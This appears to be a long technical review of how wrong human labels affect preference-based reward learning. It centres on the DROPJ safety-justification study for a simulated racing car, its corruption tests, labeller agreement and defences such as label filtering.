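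This distinction explains why Gao and colleagues found no difference between types of noise, since all of theirs was scattered. It also fits the harm that margin noise did to the half-cheetah, and it fits the pole-balancing result if that teacher was mostly guessing on similar images. It can't explain why Wu found so little damage from reversing the clearest 30% of pairs, which are also a whole class. It also doesn't cleanly separate margin noise from similarity noise. Under the formula 1/d², two clips less than about 1.4 apart get the wrong label more often than the right one, so the labels for the most similar clips are also mostly reversed as a class.

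The studies also measured different kinds of damage. Wu examined how the targeted reward models ranked answers, while Li and colleagues examined how robots behaved. Suppose one stride is worth 20.0 and another 20.1. A reward model that ranks them wrongly makes one full error in pairwise accuracy, but a policy that follows it loses only 0.1. Reversing close pairs could therefore change many rankings with little harm to behaviour. This may account for some of the 40% of choices that changed, but it doesn't explain why the average margin nearly vanished. Wu reports the effect on answer selection only for random errors, so nobody knows how targeted errors would affect a policy.

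Noisy labels can also badly distort a learned measure of danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) trained models on noisy preferences to estimate the safety cost of a simulated robot's actions, then measured the distance between the learned and true costs, with zero being a perfect match. In a navigation task, the distance for its main method was 16.8 with clean labels, 24.5 with 5% noise, 36.8 with 10% and 82.8 with 30%. In a driving task, it rose only from 5.9 to 9.4 over the same range. These distances don't measure collisions, and a robot trained on a badly distorted cost may still avoid obstacles if that cost ranks the dangerous actions correctly.

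To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to hold the number of wrong labels fixed while independently varying the difference in true reward between the options in the mislabeled comparisons and the share of each class that is reversed. It would also have to test both the reward model and the policy. The outcome matters for safety because a crash and a clean drive usually differ greatly in true reward. If the simple count of labels is right, reversing such a comparison is among the most harmful errors a person can make, but if Wu's result carries over from chatbot answers to driving, it is among the least harmful.

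## How can safety answers be given more weight?

An ordinary preference label is the same whether the rejected car drove onto the grass or just covered slightly less track. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your Agent*, therefore asked people to give a reason, called a justification, with each preference. A safety justification states that one of the options was unsafe. People in that study judged single actions while the system was running. The 2026 racing-car study's method, DROPJ, applies the idea to pairs of clips.

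### Two safety questions, then a preference

Kazantzidis and colleagues first ask whether one clip is safe and then whether the other is. In the basic game, a clip is unsafe if it shows the car on the grass. The person states a preference only if both clips are safe. Two weights then determine the label, one for safety answers and one for every other reason. The main experiments used 1 for safety and 0.75 for other reasons, which gives these labels:

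| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Preferred clip | Label | Best-fitting difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | 1 | No upper limit |
| No | Yes | Not asked | 0 | No lower limit |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0.5 | 0 |

In the earlier example, the left car barely moved and the right one took a turn cleanly. Both clips are safe, so the label is now 0.25 instead of the 0 given by a plain preference. The extra questions raised the average time per query only from 7.4 seconds, for a plain preference with a tie option, to 7.9 seconds, which adds about four minutes over 500 queries.

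The scheme discards some information about unsafe clips. Two unsafe clips count as equally bad even if one car has just left the road and the other stays on the grass throughout. If one car is returning to the road while the other is leaving it, the person skips the query, because calling the clips equal could mislead the reward model. So the model gets no direct feedback that recovering from a mistake is better than making one.

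### What the weights change in training

A label's effect on the difference in return is given by the slope of the loss, whose size equals the distance between the label and P, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip. When the model predicts that either clip is equally likely to be preferred (P = 0.5), a safety answer with a label of 1 raises the difference with a strength of 0.5, while an answer with a label of 0.75 raises it with a strength of 0.25. The safety answer therefore has twice the effect.

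The ratio changes as the model learns. At P = 0.75, the difference in return has reached the ordinary label's best value of 1.10, so that label no longer pulls on it. The safety label has no such stopping point and keeps pulling the difference up. At P = 0.9, for example, the safety label pulls it up with a strength of 0.10, while the ordinary label pulls it back down with a strength of 0.15.

Counting each safety answer twice would instead double its pull at every value of P, but ordinary preferences would still have no ceiling. Under DROPJ, an ordinary preference has the same ceiling of 1.10 whether the better car went slightly further or three times as far. This probably makes the reward model less sensitive to large differences in progress, which may be one reason the resulting car drives more slowly.

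### How errors remove the priority

Under idealised conditions, the labels can be used to calculate how many errors the safety priority can withstand. Suppose many similar queries have the same difference in return, the model fits their average label exactly, and each error reverses a label. If a share e of each type of answer is wrong, the average label falls from 1 to 1 − e for safety answers and from 0.75 to 0.75 − 0.5e for ordinary answers.

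| Share reversed | Average safety label | Difference in return | Average ordinary label | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | No upper limit | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.725 | 0.97 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.675 | 0.73 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first few errors do the most damage, as with any near-unanimous preference. A safety answer still counts for more than an error-free ordinary one at a 15% error rate, but the two count equally at 25%.

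That comparison assumes that people make mistakes only about safety. If both kinds of answer have the same error rate, the safety label stays twice as far from 0.5 as the ordinary label at any error rate below 50%. Uniform noise weakens both objectives together, whereas errors concentrated on critical queries also change which one takes priority.

A single mistake doesn't always reverse a label, however. Suppose the first clip is safe and the second is not, so the correct label is 1. Someone who overlooks the unsafe moment answers "yes" twice and then states a preference, which makes the label 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Someone who wrongly judges the safe clip unsafe answers "no" twice, which makes it 0.5. The label becomes 0 only if someone makes both mistakes or mixes up the two clips.

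False alarms are more harmful when both clips are safe. If the person prefers the first clip but mistakenly marks it as unsafe, the label changes from 0.75 to 0. Giving ordinary reasons a lower weight limits the harm from a mistaken preference, but not from a mistaken safety answer.

### Does the theorem guarantee safer behaviour?

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". Their proof divides the queries into those with at least one unsafe clip and those with none. Safety labels are further from 0.5 than other labels, so the loss has a steeper slope for them "around uncertain predictions", and training pushes the model harder to fit them.

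*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the earlier conference version of the study by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, proves the same theorem without the qualification about uncertain predictions. The qualification is necessary because the ordinary label has the steeper slope once P exceeds 0.875, although it then pulls in the opposite direction.

Even with the qualification, the proof covers only how strongly one answer changes the reward model at one moment in training. The finished model also depends on how many answers of each kind it learned from. When a second person labelled 600 of the queries, 325 were critical and 103 were non-critical, while both people skipped the rest. Safety would therefore have had a large influence on this reward model even with equal weights, though some of the critical queries were ties between two unsafe clips.

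The proof also leaves out the planner, which adds up predicted rewards over 15 steps and picks the best of 15 action sequences. If all 15 lead onto the grass, the car will drive onto the grass. If only the fastest does, the planner will pick it when the predicted gain from speed exceeds the predicted penalty for driving on the grass, and the theorem bounds neither. The proof is a reasonable argument about the direction in which training pushes the reward model, but whether the car drives more safely has to be tested in experiments.

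### What happened when the weights changed

The conference version tests 16 pairs of weights with 500 queries. Each table cell gives the average return over ten drives and the share of time steps the car spent on the grass or kerb.

| Weight for other reasons | Safety weight 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 446; 47.5% | 1,082; 21.4% | 1,272; 13.1% | 1,986; 0.2% |
| 0.75 | −235; 50.9% | 1,014; 19.2% | 1,332; 11.7% | 2,097; 0.0% |
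| 0.9 | −365; 56.7% | −173; 53.6% | 1,095; 21.7% | 2,034; 1.1% |
| 1 | −658; 76.5% | −689; 78.8% | 547; 19.2% | 2,423; 6.3% |

Each increase in the safety weight reduced the time spent on the grass, except for one in the bottom row. The results were worst when safety had less weight than other reasons, and several of those cars hardly drove along the track at all.

However, the relative pull in the proof doesn't explain the whole pattern. With a weight of 0.6 for ordinary answers and 0.75 for safety answers, a safety answer pulls an undecided model 2.5 times as strongly as an ordinary one, yet the car spent 21.4% of its time on the grass. With both weights at 1, the pulls are equal, but the car spent only 6.3% of its time there. All four cars with a safety weight of 1 did better than all twelve with a lower one.

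A possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that any safety weight below 1 limits the best difference in return. With a weight of 0.9, the best difference is 2.20, whether the car touches the grass for one step or for all 20. Because the return is a sum over steps, a penalty of 2.20 per step would fit the one-step excursion but would give the 20-step one a difference of 44. Training would then reduce the penalty per step, so short excursions would receive only a small penalty. With a weight of 1, a very large difference does no harm.

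The grid also gives a rough forecast of the effect of wrong answers. Because the loss is linear in the label, reversing a random 10% of the safety answers has the same effect on the expected loss as lowering the safety weight from 1 to 0.9. With the ordinary weight at 0.75, that change reduced the return from 2,097 to 1,332 and raised the time on the grass from zero to 11.7%. Real errors affect particular queries, which a network may memorise one by one, so the forecast could be wrong in either direction. (Kazantzidis and colleagues also corrupted answers directly.)

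The safest car was not the fastest. Setting both weights to 1 is equivalent to using plain preferences with ties, so comparing a car trained that way with one trained with weights of 0.75 and 1 isolates the effect of the justifications. They lowered the return by 13%, from 2,423 to 2,097. Under the game's scoring, this implies that the car trained with justifications covered about 210 tiles per drive, compared with about 249 for the other. It slowed down for turns, while cars trained on plain preferences often did not and briefly ran onto the grass or spun out. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that plain preferences would suit a race and justified ones a city centre.

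Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.006 for the return and p = 0.02 for the time on the grass). The tests compared ten drives by the best trained model of each type, so they show that these two models drove differently but don't measure how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the reward models again.

### When one hazard leads to another

Kazantzidis and colleagues then built a harder game with other cars on the road and potholes that slow the car down. Each hazard has its own weight. The person chooses the better clip and names the most severe hazard in either one, and that hazard's weight determines the label. For example, if a car hits another car while on the grass, only the collision weight counts. With this format, choosing the wrong clip does reverse a full-strength label.

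The weights worked much as intended when the road had potholes but no other cars. With the pothole weight lowered from 1 to 0.95, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the grass weight lowered instead, it kept well clear of potholes, even when that meant driving on the grass. Reducing either weight to 0.6 lowered the return, because the car got lost on the grass or stuck in potholes.

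When the researchers added other cars, the results were more mixed. Lowering the weight for ordinary reasons from 1 to 0.75 reduced collisions with other cars, but the car spent more time on the grass and hit more potholes. This was probably because some preferences recorded as ordinary were about safety. People had preferred clips in which the car kept its distance from an obstacle to clips in which it approached one without hitting it. Since neither clip showed an accident, the software recorded the reason as ordinary, and the lower weight reduced the influence of useful safety feedback.

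The hazards also affected each other physically. When the researchers lowered the collision weight to 0.98, the car hit other cars more often, but it also hit slightly more potholes because collisions pushed it into them. Lowering the pothole weight to 0.98 also led to more collisions, because other cars ran into the car while it was slow in a pothole. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this the carry-over effect and advise caution with the weights when hazards are connected.

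If such small changes matter, a few wrong answers might too. By the same arithmetic as before, a weight of 0.98 corresponds to reversing 2% of the answers about one hazard. People who misjudge collisions slightly more often than potholes could therefore reorder the car's priorities without anyone intending it. However, the researchers report no significance tests for these comparisons, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

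### The cost of extreme labels

Labels of 0 and 1 give safety priority, but they also lead to unstable inferences. Xu and Kankanhalli thought this instability might be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour. The racing car's reward model doesn't quite fit that description because, although its domain is narrow, it must also judge which of two safe drives is better. DROPJ partly compensates by asking people to compare safe clips directly, so the model doesn't have to infer their order from how each compares with an accident.

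Xu and Kankanhalli also show that rankings of three or more options are less prone to this instability than pairwise comparisons. A person could rank several clips at once, but each query would take longer, and nobody has combined such rankings with safety justifications.

### Safety as a separate constraint

All these schemes combine safety and progress into a single score, so enough progress can in principle outweigh an unsafe step. The alternative is to learn a separate measure of danger and set a limit on it. If r is the reward for a plan and c is its measured danger, using a penalty means maximising r − λc for some chosen weight λ, while using a constraint means maximising r among the plans whose c is below the limit.

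Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, compared the two in a simple motorway simulator. The reward was for driving at a target speed, and the safety cost covered rules such as staying in lane and not getting too close to other cars. They then changed either the goal or the road:

- When the car had to pull over to the right instead of keeping its speed, the old penalty was too strong and the car didn't complete the task. The constrained car pulled over safely.
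- When three vehicles blocked the road, the car with the penalty tried to drive through them to keep its speed. The constrained car stopped.

The penalty needed a different λ in each situation, while the constraint needed no adjustment. Even the smallest penalty that kept the car within the limit earned less reward than the constraint. DROPJ's car showed some of the same caution without a constraint. On narrowed roads and very sharp turns, it usually tried to stay on the road even if it had to stop, but Kazantzidis and colleagues give no figures for this.

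The comparison by Lindner and colleagues used the true safety cost, so it shows the advantage of a constraint that is already correct. A separate experiment tested learning a constraint from simulated yes-or-no answers about whether a way of driving was acceptable. This took about 100,000 answers with a guarantee of finding the best acceptable option, or about 1,000 without it. The racing car needed only 500 queries, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. The noise in the answers in the motorway experiment averaged out, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people consistently misjudged one hazard.

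Later methods learn constraints for more complex tasks. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes learning a safety cost from judgements of whether whole drives or robot runs were safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* combines such judgements with comparisons. Comparisons can't fix a zero point for costs, just as they can't for returns, so they can't show where the limit lies. The method therefore treats "this run is safe" as a comparison with an imaginary run at the limit, whose cost it sets to zero. During training, the algorithm raises λ while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. This in effect automates the adjustment that Lindner and colleagues had to make by hand.

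A limit on the average cost is reliable only if the sizes of the costs are estimated accurately. One accident often leads to others, so a few runs have very high true costs, which the standard Bradley-Terry model underestimates. In a navigation task with a limit of 20, a robot trained with the standard model had an average true cost of 27. A modified loss that pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs well above zero brought the true cost down to 18.5 and reduced the return by only about 4%. The earlier method from 2024 was overcautious on this task, with a cost of 8.2 but only a quarter of the return.

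Wrong safety answers shrink these costs much as they shrink DROPJ's safety priority. With the standard loss, reversing 15% of the judgements about clearly unsafe runs would limit their estimated cost to 1.73. A rule that rejects every plan with a positive cost would still reject the unsafe ones, but a limit on average cost might not, because safe runs with negative costs could offset them. The method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency, according to the paper's conclusion.

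Learning a constraint also requires feedback that separates safety from other goals. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) regards this as unrealistic when people's preferences mix several unknown objectives. DROPJ's two safety questions would provide such feedback, so the answers could train a constraint instead of shifting the labels of a single reward model. But the preference for keeping a distance from obstacles would still wrongly be treated as a goal other than safety, because people expressed it about clips that they had marked as safe.

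## What happened when a simulated car's feedback was corrupted?

Based on the label arithmetic, DROPJ should still prioritize safety after a modest number of wrong answers. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how many it could tolerate by deliberately changing answers and observing how the car then drove. They corrupted answers to non-critical queries in one test and to critical queries in another. They also had a second person answer the queries to measure how much two careful people disagree.

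### The game and the learned simulator

The car drives in Car Racing, a small open-source game that generates a new track for every drive, shows it from above in a 96-by-96-pixel image, and stops after 1,000 time steps. Its documentation, Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, calls it "the easiest control task to learn from pixels". *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) notes that wobbling around the track for a mediocre score isn't difficult, but officially solving the game requires an average of 900 points over 100 drives in a row, which leaves room for very few mistakes. Turns are the hard part because the car is powerful and has rear-wheel drive, so Gymnasium advises human players not to accelerate and turn at the same time.

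To build the simulator, Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 drives controlled with the arrow keys, mostly careful but with some deliberate trips onto the grass. One neural network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the driver's action. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* had used the same design on the same game.

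A person then drove ten times in the simulator, for about 30 seconds each, occasionally leaving the road on purpose. The software cut these drives into clips of 20 steps and paired the clips at random. If each drive lasted the full 1,000 steps, 500 pairs contain twice as many steps as the ten drives, so a typical moment appears in about two queries. The feedback may therefore include a wrong answer about one clip and a correct answer about another that overlaps it.

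A person gave all the original answers because the usual scripted teacher relies on the game's reward function, which can't score the states the simulator generates. The corruption tests therefore added errors to answers that probably already contained a few.

On the real track, the controller picks the sequence with the highest predicted return from 15 candidates every four steps. In one example, the chosen sequence steered right for one step and then went straight, with a predicted return of 0.80. Four other mostly straight sequences scored between 0.52 and 0.63. The seven sequences that turned the wheel fully to one side at the start and held it there for at least ten steps scored between −1.55 and −1.37.

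The acceptable plans in this example had similar scores, and the worst plans scored far lower. If errors in the reward model had shifted the scores by a few tenths, a different straight sequence might have scored highest, and the car would have driven a little slower or on a slightly worse line. The car would have held a hard turn at that moment only if the errors had added up to more than two points.

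Each finished model drove ten times. The researchers measured the return, using the scoring described earlier, and the grass rate, the share of the 1,000 steps that the car spent on the grass or kerb. As an upper bound, they used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with access to the true score. Its return averaged about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

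### Three versions of the questions

The study compares three ways of asking about the same kind of clips:

- DROP forces a choice between left and right. The person skips any pair that seems equal, including pairs in which both cars are on the grass.
- DROPe adds a button for "equally", so these pairs enter the training data as ties.
- DROPJ asks the two safety questions first and gives ordinary preferences a weaker label.

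DROP and DROPe treat a preference for staying on the road exactly like a preference for driving farther. DROPe and DROPJ give the same labels whenever a clip is unsafe, and differ only in how much weight they give an ordinary preference.

With the original answers, DROPJ had a significantly lower grass rate than DROP (p = 0.004) or DROPe. DROP and DROPe did not differ significantly in return or grass rate, so allowing ties seems to have mattered less than using a weaker label for ordinary preferences. DROPJ's return was significantly below DROPe's but not significantly below DROP's (p = 0.16).

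### Wrong answers about safe driving

For the first test, Kazantzidis and colleagues took the 500 answers used to train the best model of each version and randomly changed 60% of the answers for non-critical queries, where the car stays on the road in both clips. They changed answers for the same queries in all three versions.

DROP and DROPe got much worse. DROPJ lost less of its return, its ten drives varied less, and its grass rate stayed close to the minimum. The researchers show these results as box plots and give no averages in the text, so the comparison can't be much more precise than this.

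They attribute the difference to the range of the labels. A wrong answer about two safe clips can move a DROPJ label only between 0.25 and 0.75, but it can move a DROP or DROPe label from 0 to 1.

This explanation is probably right about the grass, but what the reward model learns about progress is no cleaner in DROPJ than in DROPe. DROPJ moves every ordinary label halfway towards 0.5, so correct ordinary answers lose as much strength as wrong ones. The benefit is that errors about progress interfere less with what the model learns about grass. Suppose a wrong answer favours a car hugging the edge of the road over one that drives well in the middle. In DROPe, this answer teaches the model to reward the edge as strongly as a safety answer teaches it to penalise the grass, while in DROPJ it starts with half that strength.

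The return may have held up because the planner uses only the ranking of its options. If two drives are both safe and the longer one scores higher, the car takes the longer one, however small the difference.

The study doesn't specify what "changed" means, and the severity of the test depends on it. The next table gives three possible rules and how much of the original signal each would leave in pairs with a clear preference. As before, the signal is how far the average label for the better clip exceeds one half, relative to its value without errors.

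| Rule for the selected 60% | Signal left in DROP | Signal left in DROPe and DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the preference | −20% | −20% |
| Pick a different answer at random | −20% | 10% |
| Pick any answer at random, including the original | 40% | 40% |

Under the first rule, the non-critical answers would on balance favour the worse clip, and a car that learned from them should try to make less progress. DROPJ's modest loss of return is easier to explain under one of the milder rules. Under the second rule, DROP would have received worse information than the other two, because a forced choice can only be changed to the opposite answer. The fair comparison is therefore between DROPe and DROPJ, which have the same three possible preferences. DROPJ still did better than DROPe.

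The test also left out false alarms, in which a person reports a safe clip as unsafe, because the simulated labels stayed between 0.25 and 0.75. The 60% figure therefore applies to people who misjudge which safe drive is better, not to people who raise false alarms. DROPJ's weaker labels give no protection against false alarms.

### Wrong answers about leaving the road

In the second test, the researchers corrupted up to 20% of the answers to critical queries, and all three versions collapsed. DROPJ's grass rate was somewhat resistant with up to 10% of these answers wrong but broke down after 15%. This resistance applied only to the grass rate, so the return may have fallen earlier.

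DROPJ withstood more corrupted feedback than DROPe because it gives clear ordinary preferences a label of 0.75 instead of 1. Both versions give a label of 1 or 0 when exactly one clip is unsafe. If 10% of these safety answers are reversed, their average label falls from 1 to 0.9. Clear ordinary preferences then outweigh safety in DROPe, but not in DROPJ.

By the same reasoning, DROPJ's safety answers should have outweighed the ordinary ones until a quarter of them were wrong, but the car failed sooner. This may be partly because the errors left less information to learn from. If every change was a reversal, the counting rule from earlier sections makes 500 queries with 10% errors equivalent to about 320 clean ones for the critical answers. At 15% they are equivalent to 245, and at 20% to only 180. With clean answers, DROPJ needed about 300 queries to bring the grass rate down to its minimum,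 so the rule roughly predicts some trouble between 10% and 15%.

After only 20 minutes of clean feedback, or roughly 150 queries, all three versions drove considerably better than a car that had learned from labels for single moments, such as "good" or "unsafe". A DROPJ car with the equivalent of 180 clean queries should therefore have driven passably. Because its driving collapsed instead, the wrong answers must have done harm beyond wasting some of the data.

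The experiment with different safety weights supports the same conclusion. Reducing the safety weight to 0.75 should on average have the same effect as reversing a quarter of the safety answers. The car with that weight drove badly, but it still earned 1,014 and stayed off the grass four fifths of the time. If the collapsed cars did worse than this, as "collapsed" suggests, then a few completely wrong labels do more damage than many slightly weak ones. One untested explanation is that the network learned the particular features of the mislabelled clips and the planner then picked plans that shared them.

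The car was much less sensitive to the quality of its simulator. Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated the procedure with a simulator trained on 25 recorded drives instead of 600. This simulator could barely reproduce turns, but DROPJ's return and grass rate became only slightly worse, though DROPe's worsened more. The person had answered a fresh set of queries for each simulator, so the reward model still had correct answers about the difference between road and grass. With ten recorded drives, neither version could do more than trivial driving.

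### How often did two people disagree?

Corrupting answers with a program shows how much error the car can tolerate, but not how much error to expect. To estimate this, the researchers asked a second labeller, who understood the instructions as well as the first, to answer all 600 DROPJ queries. Both labellers skipped 172 of them. The rest divide as follows.

| | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
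| Both answered and agreed | 287 | 75 |
| Both answered and disagreed | 6 | 22 |
| Only one answered | 32 | 6 |
| Total | 325 | 103 |

Where both people answered, they disagreed on 6 of 293 critical queries (2%) and 22 of 97 non-critical ones (23%). The researchers attributed the six critical disagreements to oversights and debatable clips, and the other 22 to debatable clips alone, such as one of a car zigzagging down the road.

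A car trained on the second person's answers averaged a return of 2,086 over ten drives and never touched the grass. The first person's car had averaged 2,097, which was not significantly different (p = 0.677). With only ten drives each and a spread of about 255 points between drives, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of 10%, but the observed gap was only 11 points.

However, the second person's car came close to the edge of the road slightly more often than the first's. The second person had mostly treated borderline clips as safe, while the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The grass rate does not reflect this difference because it only counts steps after the car has left the road.

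If both people make independent errors at the same rate, the formula for repeated answers converts their disagreement rate into an error rate. A disagreement rate of 2% corresponds to an error rate of about 1% per person, and 23% corresponds to about 13%. These figures are rough because the formula was meant for two possible answers, and here there were at least three. If the clips were debatable, the 13% is hardly an error rate, since neither person was necessarily wrong.

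Even so, the tests imposed much higher rates than these. DROPJ's grass rate began to worsen when somewhat more than 10% of critical answers were wrong, about ten times the estimated rate for these two people. That estimate is based on only six disagreements, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, a disagreement rate of about 4.4%, implies an error rate of only 2.3%. On non-critical queries, the car coped with changes to 60% of the answers, compared with an estimated 13% in practice.

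The agreement is weaker evidence against mistakes that both people would make. If neither noticed a wheel touching the kerb in a blurred clip, their answers would match and both would be counted as correct.

### Counting both kinds of error on the same scale

In the two tests, the car tolerated an error rate four to six times as high for answers about ordinary driving (60%) as for answers about safety (10% to 15%). The difference in the number of errors is smaller, because far more of the queries were about safety. Of the 428 queries that at least one person answered, 325 were critical, or about 76%. Kazantzidis and colleagues don't convert their percentages into numbers of answers, but a set of 500 answers with the same mix would have about 380 critical and 120 non-critical ones.

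| Test | Wrong answers out of 500 | Share of all answers | Result for DROPJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of non-critical changed | 72 | 14% | Small loss of return, grass rate near minimum |
| 10% of critical wrong | 38 | 8% | Some resistance on the grass rate |
| 15% of critical wrong | 57 | 11% | Last level before the breakdown |
| 20% of critical wrong | 76 | 15% | Collapse |

Seen this way, the gap is a factor of 1.3 to 1.9, rather than four to six. These factors don't measure how much worse a safety error is, because the researchers tried only 72 wrong non-critical answers and DROPJ had not failed at that point. It might have withstood errors in all 120.

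The first and last rows are more informative because they involve nearly the same number of wrong answers. The car stayed on the road with 72 errors about ordinary driving, but not with 76 errors about safety. For DROPJ, then, errors on critical queries did more harm than a similar number of errors elsewhere, which is the study's most direct evidence on the question.

Some of that difference is by design, because a reversed safety answer moves a DROPJ label by 1, while a reversed ordinary preference moves it by 0.5. DROPe's labels have no such difference, so it would better show whether safety errors are worse in themselves. DROPe deteriorated badly in the first test and collapsed in the second, but without exact figures for both, we can't tell which did more damage.

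The counts depend on whether the researchers' figure of 500 includes skipped queries. If it does, as the 600 in the second labeller's breakdown does, then only about 357 answers reached the reward model, and the four counts in the table fall to roughly 51, 27, 41 and 54. The proportions between them stay the same, but the car could then tolerate only about 40 wrong safety answers.

Uniform noise that reversed 15% of all 500 answers would corrupt about 57 critical answers and 18 non-critical ones. The critical errors alone would reach the level beyond which DROPJ broke down, so the 60% figure can't be used to predict what happens when someone is careless about every answer. The simulated walker and half-cheetah also did worse with uniform noise, but they declined more gradually and still earned a fair return with a fifth of their labels reversed.

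### Limits of the experiment

*Data for 'Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications'* (Kazantzidis, 2025) states that the feedback came from the paper's own researchers, who knew what the reward model was supposed to learn and why each question mattered. Hired labellers working through hundreds of clips might well make more than one error in a hundred about safety.

The skip button may matter even more. In 32 critical queries, one person answered and the other skipped, which was five times as common as open disagreement. Both skipped another 172 queries, some because the simulator had produced a garbled image and some because the case was unclear. If they had been forced to guess on these 172, and three quarters were critical, about 65 of the roughly 130 extra critical answers would be wrong. Together with the 1% of errors on the other 325, this would raise the error rate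 on critical queries to about 15%, DROPJ's limit. This estimate is pessimistic because real footage wouldn't contain the simulator's glitches, but it shows that the low error rate depends partly on letting people skip.

The breaking points might also shift if the test were repeated with other randomly chosen sets of wrong answers, which the researchers don't report doing. Thirty-eight errors that mostly concern brief contact with the kerb could have a very different effect from 38 that favour driving straight into the grass. The tests also started from the best model of each version, and a retrained model will tend to do worse than the best one even if the answers are unchanged, so the clean models set a baseline that is somewhat too high.

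Others could settle some of this fairly easily, without collecting new human answers. Kazantzidis lists the original answers to 600 queries for each version, along with the trained simulator, but no corrupted answers or models trained on them. The code repository, *DROPJ* by ilkaza, has instructions for switching between the three versions but describes no script for the corruption tests. Other researchers could choose an explicit rule for corrupting the answers, generate 20 random sets of errors at each rate, retrain the reward models and measure how much the breaking point varies.

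Ten drives per model is also a small sample for a claim about safety. A car that never touches the grass in ten drives could still do so in up to 26% of drives, at the 95% confidence limit. The official standard for solving the game uses an average over 100 drives.

### What doesn't follow for real cars

The result doesn't show that a real car could tolerate one wrong safety answer in ten, because danger on this track has a clear boundary between grey road and green grass. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reports that noise had a milder effect in its driving task than in robot navigation, and attributes this to similarly clear boundaries, such as lane lines and explicit limits on the distance between vehicles. Errors could do more harm where a hazard is harder to define. In the same paper, a safety method lost its advantage over the standard Bradley-Terry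 model as noise increased. In the navigation task, its learned cost was much closer to the true cost with 5% noise (a distance of 24.5, versus 53.4 for Bradley-Terry), but slightly further away with 30% noise (82.8 versus 79.6).

The results don't show that mistakes about ordinary driving are harmless, either. The researchers ran their corruption tests only in the basic game, where grass is the only hazard and two safe clips differ mainly in progress. In the version with potholes and other cars, people's ordinary preferences also taught the car to keep its distance from obstacles, so changing 60% of those answers might well have caused collisions.

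The cars trained on clean feedback also handled several conditions that their simulator hadn't included. They could drive the track clockwise, and they did nearly as well on a wider road or with a larger car. The study doesn't report the same trials for cars trained on corrupted feedback. A reward model trained on a few dozen wrong answers might work on familiar tracks but fail on a road that resembles one of the mislabelled clips.

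## Which defences against bad feedback work?

DROPJ gives ordinary preferences less weight, which limits the damage from mistakes in them, but it can't detect a wrong answer or compensate for one. Other methods remove suspicious labels, correct the loss for an assumed error rate, change the reward model or improve the questions. Each relies on assumptions about which answers are wrong, and if those assumptions don't hold, the defence can do worse than ordinary training.

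### Filtering suspicious labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label that conflicts with the model's prediction is more likely to be wrong. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses this tendency to filter labels by their cross-entropy loss.

1. If the loss is below a lower threshold, the label stays in the training data.
2. If the loss is above an upper threshold, the filter reverses the label.
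3. If the loss lies between the two, the filter leaves the label out.

The reward model trains on the kept and reversed labels. The filter then sorts all the labels again, so it can restore a label it discarded earlier.

RIME's lower threshold relies on the assumption that every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives each correct label a probability of at least exp(−ρ). A wrong label has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), so its loss is at least about −log ρ + ρ/2. With ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses below 0.1 and wrong ones have losses above 2.35, so they are easy to separate. With ρ = 0.69, the two bounds meet and separation is no longer guaranteed. The argument therefore works only if the model already gives every correct label a fairly high probability, which it can't do for close comparisons. RIME also raises the threshold early in training, when the robot's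 behaviour is changing and even correct labels can have high losses.

A filter can reinforce its own mistakes, because discarding correct labels makes the reward model's predictions worse, which leads the filter to discard more correct labels. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the reward model before any feedback arrives, using a bonus that the robot earns for reaching unfamiliar states. With 30% of labels wrong, this warm start reduced the drop in performance when the walker and the quadruped switched to learning from preferences.

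Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that have no filter: PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. Across different patterns and rates of error, RIME was the best method in 6% of cases on the half-cheetah robot, 37% on the walker and 44% on the quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first in 25% of cases, so RIME did better than an equal share on the walker and quadruped but fell well below it on the half-cheetah.

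The filter gave no dependable advantage in the comparison, but the results don't show that it usually did harm. RUNE, which encourages exploration where the learned reward is uncertain, was the most stable of the four. SURF often did worst, probably because it labels extra pairs with its own reward model, which multiplies any errors.

Yuan and colleagues adapted RIME to a fixed set of answers from 100 crowd workers. On simulated walking and running, the filter raised the average score of a simple reward model from 60.7 to 67.3. On robot-arm tasks, the success rate was about the same without the filter (62.7%) as with it (62.5%). Yuan and colleagues argue that the filter threw away informative close comparisons and lowered scores on recordings of near-expert behaviour. But in their results table, the filtered model scores higher on all three of those tasks, sometimes only slightly.

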